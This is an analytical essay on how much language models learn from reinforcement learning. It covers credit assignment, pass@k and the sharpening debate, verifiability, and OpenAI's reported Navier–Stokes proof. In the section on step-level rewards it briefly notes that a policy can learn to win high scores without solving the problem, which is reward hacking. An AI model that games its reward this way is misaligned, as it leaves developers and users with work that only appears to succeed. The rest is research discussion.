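Theorists have calculated how much more data a learner needs without a transition model in one well-understood setting. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two learners on a machine whose next state is a linear function of its current state and controls, plus random noise. The goal is to keep the state near zero. The model-based learner fits the equations of motion to data from $N$ runs with random controls, then uses them to compute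 the best controls. The model-free learner uses the policy gradient.

Suppose $n$ numbers describe the state, there are $d$ controls, and each run lasts $T$ steps. The table gives each learner's excess cost, up to constants, on a simple family of such machines, and compares the learners for $n = 10$, $d = 5$ and $T = 100$.

| Learner | Excess cost after $N$ runs | Relative to model-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
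| Model-based | $nd/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, in effect no baseline | $T^2dn^3/N$ | 1,000,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact value function | $Tdn^2/N$ | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantages | $d^2n/N$ | 5 |

In the last row, Tu and Recht gave the learner exact advantages, which specify how much better each action was than the policy's average. This solves credit assignment, and nearly the whole gap disappears. In this problem, then, most of the benefit of a transition model comes from correct credit assignment. But the learner would need to know the dynamics to compute exact advantages itself.

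Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, proved a much larger gap. In a family of environments they constructed, a model-based learner finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the number of steps $H$, while any model-free learner needs on the order of $2^H$ attempts to be reliable across the family. For 30 steps, that is about a billion attempts. By "model-free" they mean that the learner has access to a situation only through the scores that a given set of value functions or policies assigns to the possible actions. The model-based learner starts with a list of candidate models that includes the true one, which is a strong assumption. Sun and colleagues note that other work found almost no gap in environments small enough for a learner to keep a table entry for every state.

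Neither result applies directly to a pre-trained language model. Tu and Recht's learner starts with its controls at zero in a linear system, whereas a language model starts with a policy that already passes many tasks. The language model also reads the situation directly, as text. Sun and colleagues show that their lower bound no longer holds when a rich enough set of functions lets the learner recover the situation, and a network with billions of weights can represent a very rich set. Their bound also describes the worst case over environments that a learner has no reason to tell apart in advance, and pre-training gives a language model many such reasons.

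GRPO still wastes information in the way that underlies both theorems. A failed repair may produce pages of error messages, but GRPO does not train the model to predict them.

### Measured returns on computing power

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to reinforcement learning directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors (GPU-hours). They trained mainly a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems and tracked its pass rate $R$ on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve in the computing power $C$:

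$$R - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computing power needed for half the total gain, and $B$ the steepness. With $B = 2$, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times, so going from 90% to 99% takes more than twice as much computing power as reaching 90%. The curve is predictable enough to use for planning. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half.

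The reward never carried more than one bit per attempt, but the amount models learned from it varied widely. In one set of runs, greater numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling on performance from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model overtook the eight-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly affected how fast the models learned. Scarcity of attempts was not the only obstacle, because with a ceiling well below 1, more attempts at the same problems would not have led to a perfect score.

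In a successor from October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about prediction. They trained Qwen and Gemma models for 200 updates with 8,192 attempts each, or about 1.6 million attempts per run. They derived conditions under which S-shaped curves, or straight lines in the logarithm of computing power, should approximate progress. How well early results predicted later ones varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. A curve fitted to mathematics results is therefore a reasonable guide to further training on mathematics, but it is doubtful that it would predict progress in anything else.

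In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance only as much as a 100-fold increase in the computation a model uses to answer. He expected such increases in training to become impractical soon. However, his estimate is based on one company's models, and Khatri and colleagues' experiments show that a better training recipe or a larger base model can considerably reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed.

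### Spreading the cost and starting from a better model

The reply that training is a one-time cost works well for common skills, but it fails for rare knowledge and for attempts that nobody can buy. Suppose a skill takes a million attempts at a dollar each. If a billion sessions use it, training adds a tenth of a cent to each session, but if it is the private accounting routine of a firm with fifty employees, training adds 20,000 dollars per employee. Patel accepts the reply for common skills. In his June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he takes the companies' revenue as evidence that training on common tasks is enormously valuable, however inefficient it is.

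Pre-training also raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts, so the model learns more from each attempt. If the pass rate goes from 0.001 to 0.1, the average information per attempt rises about fortyfold, to 0.47 bits, and the share of 16-attempt groups from which the model learns something rises from 1.6% to 81%. Millidge writes that developers now raise the pass rate deliberately by adding a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by next-token prediction from text that resembles the work to come, such as records of agents using tools. In his account, reinforcement learning can then make small, very precise changes to the model, but it could never teach the model a language from scratch.

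This reply is sound, but the model can learn from practice only after people have done a lot of work to produce the material that makes success likely. Patel points to training-data companies' job listings for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample solutions and marking schemes and explain their reasoning.

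### Denser signals

Developers could also get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit, such as scoring a repair by the share of tests it passes. Ord observes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

A learned value function estimates the chance of success at every point in an attempt. In the calendar repair, the estimate might be 25% at the start, 60% once the model has found the date routine, and 10% after it deletes a function that other files need. The training program can then credit the discovery and penalise the deletion, even though both happened in the same attempt. Tu and Recht's table shows how much this could save if the estimates were exact. But the value function learns from the same sparse results as the policy, and when its estimates are wrong,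 the training program assigns credit wrongly. Millidge reports that developers have tried value functions on language models and that plain GRPO-style training outperforms them.

Step-level rewards use a separate model to score each reasoning step, so an attempt with a wrong answer can still earn credit for a sound start. They give many signals per attempt, but someone must define what a good step is, and the policy can learn to get high scores instead of solving the problem. DeepSeek described such difficulties in its report on R1.

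Self-distillation from written feedback seems better suited to language models. The model makes an attempt and receives informative feedback, such as an error message that names the failing line. The program then shows the same model this feedback and has it reassess the attempt token by token. Where the model assigns a token a much lower probability with the feedback than without it, training lowers the probability it assigns without the feedback. A 50-token error message at 3 bits per token holds about 150 bits, while the reward holds at most one, and the reassessment also indicates where the attempt went wrong. Hübotter and colleagues reported in 2026 that such training learned more from each attempt than reward-only methods did on programming and science problems. The method is limited by how well the model understands the feedback. An error message that leaves the model's predictions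 unchanged teaches it nothing, and some failures, such as a lost election, come with no error message.

These methods weaken the first premise for tasks with informative feedback, because the one-bit limit applies only to the reward, not to the other information an attempt produces.

### The comparison with people

The Dwarkesh Podcast figure that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training comes from comparing word counts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times. The figure therefore applies to pre-training and does not directly measure what a model learns from an attempt.

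The comparison between children and models also depends on whether sensory input counts as data. A human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, so by the age of twelve a child's eyes have delivered roughly 15 times as much information as the largest text collections used for open models contain. Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar observation about their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This reply is strong because vision supplies most of the sensory total, yet people without it do not fall far behind. The same essay considers whether children learn faster because they choose what to explore. In theory that could explain the entire gap, but what children choose does not look like especially good data.

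Prior knowledge explains more. When Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters, the time people needed rose from under two minutes to over twenty. A network that starts from nothing has even less prior knowledge to use than those players, so comparing it with an adult is unfair. Patel objects that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to hold a trained network. That rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a model's weights, but Patel allows that evolution could still have passed on compact advantages, such as what to find rewarding.

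Size explains only a small part of the hundred-thousandfold gap between how much data brains and language models need. The brain has over 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion weights, and larger models do need less data. In the standard formula for pre-training, prediction error has one term that shrinks with the number of weights and another that shrinks with the amount of data $D$, in proportion to $1/D^{0.28}$. When developers divide computing power optimally between the two, the first term is about 0.8 times the second. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first term, so the second could grow 1.8-fold without any loss of accuracy. This would reduce the data needed by a factor of $1.8^{1/0.28}$, or about 8. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates the formula to infinite size.

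Better algorithms can close much of the gap in narrow settings. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that plans with a learned transition model, had a higher average score than human players across 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It beat the human score in 15 of the games. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration before any reward, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000. So neural networks are not inherently slow to learn, though this one used a lot of computation for each moment of play.

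A fairer test of the first premise compares an educated adult with a pre-trained model when both learn something new. Patel notes that a student works through a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO may use hundreds or thousands of attempts. The experiments above used 16 or 32 attempts per problem on each pass. The model therefore uses tens to thousands of times as many attempts per problem. It also trains on more problems, but it is far from clear that the total gap reaches a factor of a million. This comparison also covers only learning that changes the weights. The same models can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in the prompt.

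## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities

After thousands of attempts at similar problems, a model may have learned a new skill, or it may have become reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers call the second outcome sharpening. If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills, pre-training sets the limit of what a model can do, and the companies' millions of training tasks will bring models closer to that limit without raising it.

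### Pass@k

To tell the two outcomes apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%. The model fails 256 times in a row with probability $0.99^{256}$, or about 8%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Its pass@1, which is its average score on the problem, is 1%.

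An experimenter doesn't know $p$ and has to work from a sample of $n$ attempts, of which $c$ are correct. Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard estimator is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain at least one correct attempt:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. The cruder method gives 0.44.

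Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. If the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other, pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across many models. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B on six collections of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and on problems with diagrams. The trained models were ahead at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one collection, Minerva, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$.

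They also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives the results as percentages.

| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
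| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became nearly three times as likely to solve a test problem on the first attempt. But with 256 attempts at each problem, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model.

A base model can guess the right number despite bad reasoning, which could inflate its score. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In one collection, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. On AIME24, a set of thirty competition problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

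The evidence that pass@256 fails to rise is stronger than the evidence that it falls. In shorter runs with six algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Some of the tests also left little room for improvement. On the MATH500 collection, the base model's pass@256 was already 96.2%.

A network of the same size could learn more from a different kind of training. A model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at both small and large $k$. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current reinforcement learning methods and suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change the result.

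### The reweighting theorem

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, gave the sharpening view a mathematical form. Many training recipes maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is a number $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $a = e^{1/\beta}$, and then rescales all probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the base model gives correct answers to a prompt with total probability $Q$, the ideal trained model gives them with probability

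$$\frac{aQ}{1-Q+aQ}$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. A success rate of 1% becomes 99.6%, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 69%. A rate of one in a billion only becomes about 1 in 45,000, and if $Q$ is exactly zero, it stays zero. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a similar proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family makes progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

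Ni and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch, so that they knew exactly what pre-training had contained. The tasks were operations on short strings, such as replacing each letter according to a fixed table or moving the first letter to the end. A model whose earlier training included only one and two replacements in a row scored 0% on three, and still scored 0% after GRPO. When 2.5% to 33.3% of the pre-training examples had three replacements, GRPO raised the score by 8 to 39 percentage points. A model that had practised replacing letters and moving letters, but never both in the same problem, also stayed at 0% on problems that combined them.

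### Why the theorem settles less than it seems to

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so $Q$ is never exactly zero, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. How far training can raise a tiny $Q$ depends on the penalty, which developers choose. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value that Yue and colleagues tried, the factor $a$ is a number with 435 digits. Their main runs had no penalty, so the theorem sets no upper limit there for any $Q$ above zero. In practice, the obstacle is that GRPO has too few successes to learn from. Developers can get around this, for example by rewarding partial success at first or by starting with easier problems.

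Training also involves many updates, and after each one the attempts come from the updated model. A solution that the base model would find once in a billion attempts may be fairly common for a model that has trained on related problems for a week. The theorem leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately, as if the model kept its answers in a table with one row per prompt. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one problem changes its answers to others.

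The effect is largest when a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the steep fall in success on longer problems a "multiplicative barrier". If a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.02%. If practice on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 12% of the time, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. Training has only made the individual steps more reliable, but the model now solves problems it almost never solved before. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether one considers the steps or the whole problem.

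### Experiments in which new skills appear

One way to look for new skills is to train for longer. ProRL (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. From time to time they replaced the base model in the penalty with the current model, so the limit in the theorem moved with the training. The trained model did better than its base model even at large $k$ on some tasks where the base model was weak. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) point to ProRL's results on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, but note that such a large and mixed set of training problems makes it hard to tell why the new abilities appeared.

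Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a cleaner experiment. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for instance by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B what each function does through supervised training. They then trained it with GRPO on problems that apply one function to the result of another, giving it only the function names and the input string. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the GRPO training.

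Practice on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Practice on single functions left accuracy near zero on all chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, supervised training on the model's own successful attempts, with the same pairs of functions. Accuracy on new pairs reached 15%, compared with 64% for GRPO, and accuracy on chains of three reached at most 2.6%, compared with 27% for GRPO. These results support Millidge's observation that reinforcement learning works better than such supervised training.

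Pass@k also differed from what the sharpening view predicts on chains of five functions, where the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at $k=1$ to about 25 at $k=1024$. On chains of one or two, the starting model caught up as $k$ grew, as in the experiments on mathematics. On chains of three, the starting model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers. The trained model never did, and most of its remaining mistakes were about what a single function does.

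Sun, Cao and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it that could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. In one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with four billion weights did not solve a single test puzzle in 128 attempts. The model made no progress when trained using GRPO with a pass/fail reward. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed. Once it had begun to find some complete solutions, though still with a success rate below 1%, they switched back to the pass/fail reward. The success rate barely changed for another 450 updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

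The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's pass@128. This is consistent with the claim that GRPO needs some success to start from, because the partial reward steered the model towards its first solutions. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, however, the same method helped the model pass somewhat more tests, but it never solved a puzzle.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final string. The model first became more reliable at applying single rules. It then began to merge several rules into one valid step and reused these shortcuts on other problems. Rejection fine-tuning also led to shortcuts, but many were invalid. When simplifying logic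 circuits, a Qwen3 model trained with GRPO found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that its starting version rarely found within 1,024.

### The conditions for new skills

The experiments consistently show that the model needs the component skills first. Yuan and colleagues tested their string-trained model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the model had already learned the basic Countdown skills, practice on nested string functions raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35%. A model without those skills failed completely. The same dependence probably explains why Ni and colleagues got uneven results when they applied GRPO to ordinary models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2 percentage points on mathematics and 5.2 on a pharmaceutical test, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 on mathematics and 16.7 on the pharmaceutical test.

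Practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. Training on problems that require a combination works much better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), each training problem linked two ordinary mathematics problems, so that the second needed the answer to the first. On test problems with three links, a model with four billion weights scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after training on the unlinked problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

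Researchers disagree about whether a model must already be able to combine skills a little for reinforcement learning to improve that ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if its earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model could solve each problem separately. This agrees with Ni and colleagues' results on small transformers but seems to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model, Llama-3.1-8B, had not previously been trained on chains of the string functions. A plausible explanation is that its pre-training data included other kinds of nested functions, so it could solve some chains of two from the start.

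The training problems must also have the right difficulty. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models on artificial reasoning tasks and controlled every stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but within the model's reach. They also recommended rewarding correct intermediate steps. However, according to a *Reproduction logbook* from a challenge to re-check published papers, such rewards made the model take fewer shortcuts but reduced its pass@128 on the hardest tasks from 43% to 3% or less. Partial credit can therefore do harm, although it was essential in the Manufactoria experiment.

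The difficulty of the training problems also explains much of the decline that Yue and colleagues measured. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. This training makes the model's most likely solution even more likely and reduces the probability of others that it may need for other problems. When the model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's. The model may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time. But the experiment also found that some problems the base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable during training.

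In these experiments, reinforcement learning has not produced a kind of solution that differs from everything the model practised. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. On problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, its success rate rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. It stayed near zero on problems that required a new insight, for example that certain starting positions make the motion repeat exactly. *OMEGA* reports the same result for mathematics problems that need an unfamiliar strategy. Progress can be uneven even within one task. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) observed that a model trained on Countdown learned to handle more numbers and new forms of expression, but remained weak on expressions that nest ever deeper on the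 right-hand side.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that, in arithmetic, training changed the model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of reasoning errors. The paper presents this as evidence for the sharpening view. Pre-trained models have already had a lot of practice in arithmetic, so the other experiments would also lead us to expect sharpening on this task.

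### A Millennium Prize problem

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and problems whose answers were already known. The strongest models of 2026 have solved problems that no mathematician had solved. In September, OpenAI published an unreleased model's proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), nobody had known for roughly 90 years whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. The model proved that it can under a smooth external force, because a vortex can shrink and spin faster until its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

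According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI started with about 100 copies of the model working as agents and increased this to as many as 10,000. In 88 hours, they exchanged 2.7 million messages, and the work on this problem took about 130 billion tokens. If a serious attempt at the proof takes a million tokens, that is enough for 130,000 attempts. A model that finds a proof once in 50,000 independent attempts would then have a 93% chance of finding it, by the formula for pass@k.

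The agents did better than independent attempts because they could build on each other's results. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas, and each attempt at a lemma has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An agent working alone proves both about once in a million attempts. A group that shares its results needs about a thousand attempts for each lemma. This kind of search lowers the multiplicative barrier without changing the weights.

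Training contributed as well, since OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable in mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model at the time. To separate the effect of training from that of search, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same number of agents and tokens. Without that comparison, the proof is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model new ways to reason, or it may have raised the probability of useful steps from very low to low, which was enough for the search to find the proof.

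Even if the sharpening view is right, the proof shows that a model limited by its pre-training can do more than reproduce what people already know, because nobody had written this proof down before. A model that combines familiar techniques reliably and often enough can reach results that no person has reached.

A dispute about the training data makes it harder to judge how much of the idea came from the model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpoge, the Anthropic mathematician, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's programming tool Codex. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen this work before it was published, and acknowledged that the two had priority on the related Euler equations. The Pioneer reported that the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's Codex sessions had helped improve its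 models.

OpenAI had run the model on all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and announced a solution to one. Two months later, Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A model's failure after a large search is therefore weak evidence about what a later model, or a model working with a mathematician, can do.

Search on this scale works in mathematics because a checker can pick out the one correct proof among thousands of failures. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof took another 17 hours. A lawyer who receives 256 draft arguments still has to find the two or three that are sound. For such work, a high pass@256 is of little use, and users mostly need sharpening, which raises pass@1.

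## What makes a task suitable for this training

According to the sceptical argument, model-free reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check and that developers can repeat. A task can meet one requirement but not the other, and it can meet either one only partly.

### The parts of verifiability

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), generalised from such cases. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He splits verifiability into five properties:

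- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once, which in practice means that each one is cheap.
- The result closely tracks the real quality of the solution, so there is little noise.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The speed and cost of marking matter because training needs so many attempts. A person who spent ten minutes marking each of the 1.6 million attempts in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs would need 133 working years. Ranking attempts matters most when a model still fails at everything, as the Manufactoria experiment showed.

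Developers can make some tasks easier to verify by preparing in advance, such as by writing an answer key or software tests. For other tasks, preparation hardly helps. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet, such as Wei's example "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes a second to propose but years to test.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. As Wei notes, a benchmark rarely becomes popular if it is hard to score.

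### Repeatability

In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that verifiability cannot be the whole explanation, because AI has been slow to learn computer use (operating websites and ordinary programs as a person does), even though these tasks often have an obvious check, such as whether an order went through. He concedes that the delay has other causes, since pre-training includes less good material that combines text with images, and video fills up the context window quickly. But he thinks people underrate repeatability, which is hard to achieve on a shop's website because the site blocks mass attempts and changes from one hour to the next.

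The changes matter because GRPO learns by comparing attempts. If all attempts start from the same point, differences in their results come from the model's choices or from chance. But if half the attempts start with a website in a state where 90% succeed, and the other half in a state where 10% succeed, 64% of the variation in reward comes from the starting state. Training then reinforces or discourages the model's choices as if they had caused that variation.

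Developers can get round the problem by building clones of websites and office programs. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write faithful clones itself. His explanation is plausible, but no experiment has separated repeatability from the other causes, and he told Sanderson that it was a naive theory from someone outside the companies. Some computer work is also harder to check than a purchase. Scale Labs's *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026) lists drafting financial memos among the jobs of computer-use agents, and a program can check a memo's figures more easily than its judgement.

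The table places six tasks on both scales. The ratings are rough.

| Task | Verifiability | Repeatability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Very high: a program checks every step | Very high |
| Software patch | High: tests take minutes and allow partial credit, but miss some faults | Very high: developers copy the container |
| Online purchase | High: the order exists or it does not | Low on the live site, high on a clone |
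| Scientific theory | Low at first: decisive evidence may take decades | Mixed: scientists can repeat many experiments, but not the development of a theory |
| Court case | Medium: the ruling is clear, but it takes months or years and depends on much besides the argument | Very low |
| Building a company | Medium: accountants can measure profit, but it takes years and luck plays a part | Very low |

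Proofs and patches score high on both scales, so we cannot tell from rapid progress on them which property matters more. The online purchase is more informative because its two ratings differ.

### When a scientific theory would earn its reward

Science might seem to belong higher in the table, since experiments test theories. In a May 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel used the history of astronomy to argue that the decisive tests often come far too late to train on. In 1543, Copernicus proposed that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. In Ptolemy's established theory, everything circled the Earth. Tycho Brahe later offered a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. A developer who wanted to reward the best theory could have used several measures:

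| Possible reward | Available | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of predicted planetary positions | 1543 | Ptolemy beats Copernicus |
| A natural explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards | 1543 | Copernicus beats Ptolemy, but Brahe's later theory does equally well |
| Correct prediction that Venus has phases like the Moon's | 1610 | Copernicus and Brahe both succeed |
| Accuracy after Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses | By 1619 | The Sun-centred theory beats Ptolemy |
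| Stellar parallax, a yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars | 1838 | Copernicus beats Brahe |

Accuracy, the most obvious reward, would have trained a model to prefer Ptolemy's incorrect theory to Copernicus's for decades. Simplicity would not have given an agreed score either. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called Copernicus's theory a lot simpler than Ptolemy's, but Patel points out in his essay that Copernicus had to add circles because he rejected one of Ptolemy's mathematical devices. The Greeks dismissed Aristarchus's Sun-centred theory, from the third century BC, because they saw no parallax, and a reward that depended on seeing it would have arrived more than 2,000 years late. Patel overstates the wait somewhat, since James Bradley's discovery of the aberration of starlight in the 1720s was already strong evidence that the Earth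 moves.

A quick reward can mislead too. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also deviated, by 43 arcseconds per century, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein explained the deviation in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Training that rewarded the Neptune prediction would have strengthened the habit of explaining deviations with unseen planets, which failed on Mercury. The Vulcan prediction would not clearly have earned a reward of zero either, because a Newtonian could always suggest that the planet was too small to see or that dust was hiding it.

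Tao gave an example in which even correct predictions were a fluke. Johann Bode fitted a simple formula to the distances of the six known planets from the Sun. The formula matched Uranus and then Ceres, both discovered later, but it was far off for Neptune. Kepler had fitted his third law to equally few data points, and that law turned out to be right.

Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves before 1838, relying on what Patel describes as a mixture of judgement and heuristics that nobody can state well enough to turn into a reward. This history shows that developers cannot train a model directly to produce great theories by waiting for evidence to settle which ones are right, though a model might still acquire the necessary judgement from pre-training. Narrower parts of science are better suited to this training. Kepler tested one relationship after another against Brahe's precise observations,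 and Patel thinks language models could do that kind of search wherever such data exist.

### Proofs and questions

Mathematics has a similar divide. A program can check a proof, and AI now proves theorems that mathematicians care about, but Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026) that proof is only one part of the subject and not the deepest. Even with a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, somebody would have to choose what to prove, because more different statements could be written on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Ord also argues that if a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one.

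An AI has to find good questions without generating most of the bad ones. Recognising a good question when one appears isn't enough, because there are too many candidates for any machine to look at them all. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can find good questions like this. No benchmark measures the ability, and for the same reason developers have no verifiable reward for teaching it.

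Sanderson told Patel that Évariste Galois would have done badly under a reward for solving open problems. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a general formula exists for fifth-degree equations, like the one taught in school for quadratics. Niels Abel proved that there is none, which would have scored 1. Galois then studied the symmetries of the solutions, which would have scored 0 because he solved no problem that others recognised as open. The academy rejected his incomplete papers. About forty years after his death, Camille Jordan turned his ideas into something like modern group theory, which twentieth-century physicists used to predict quarks.

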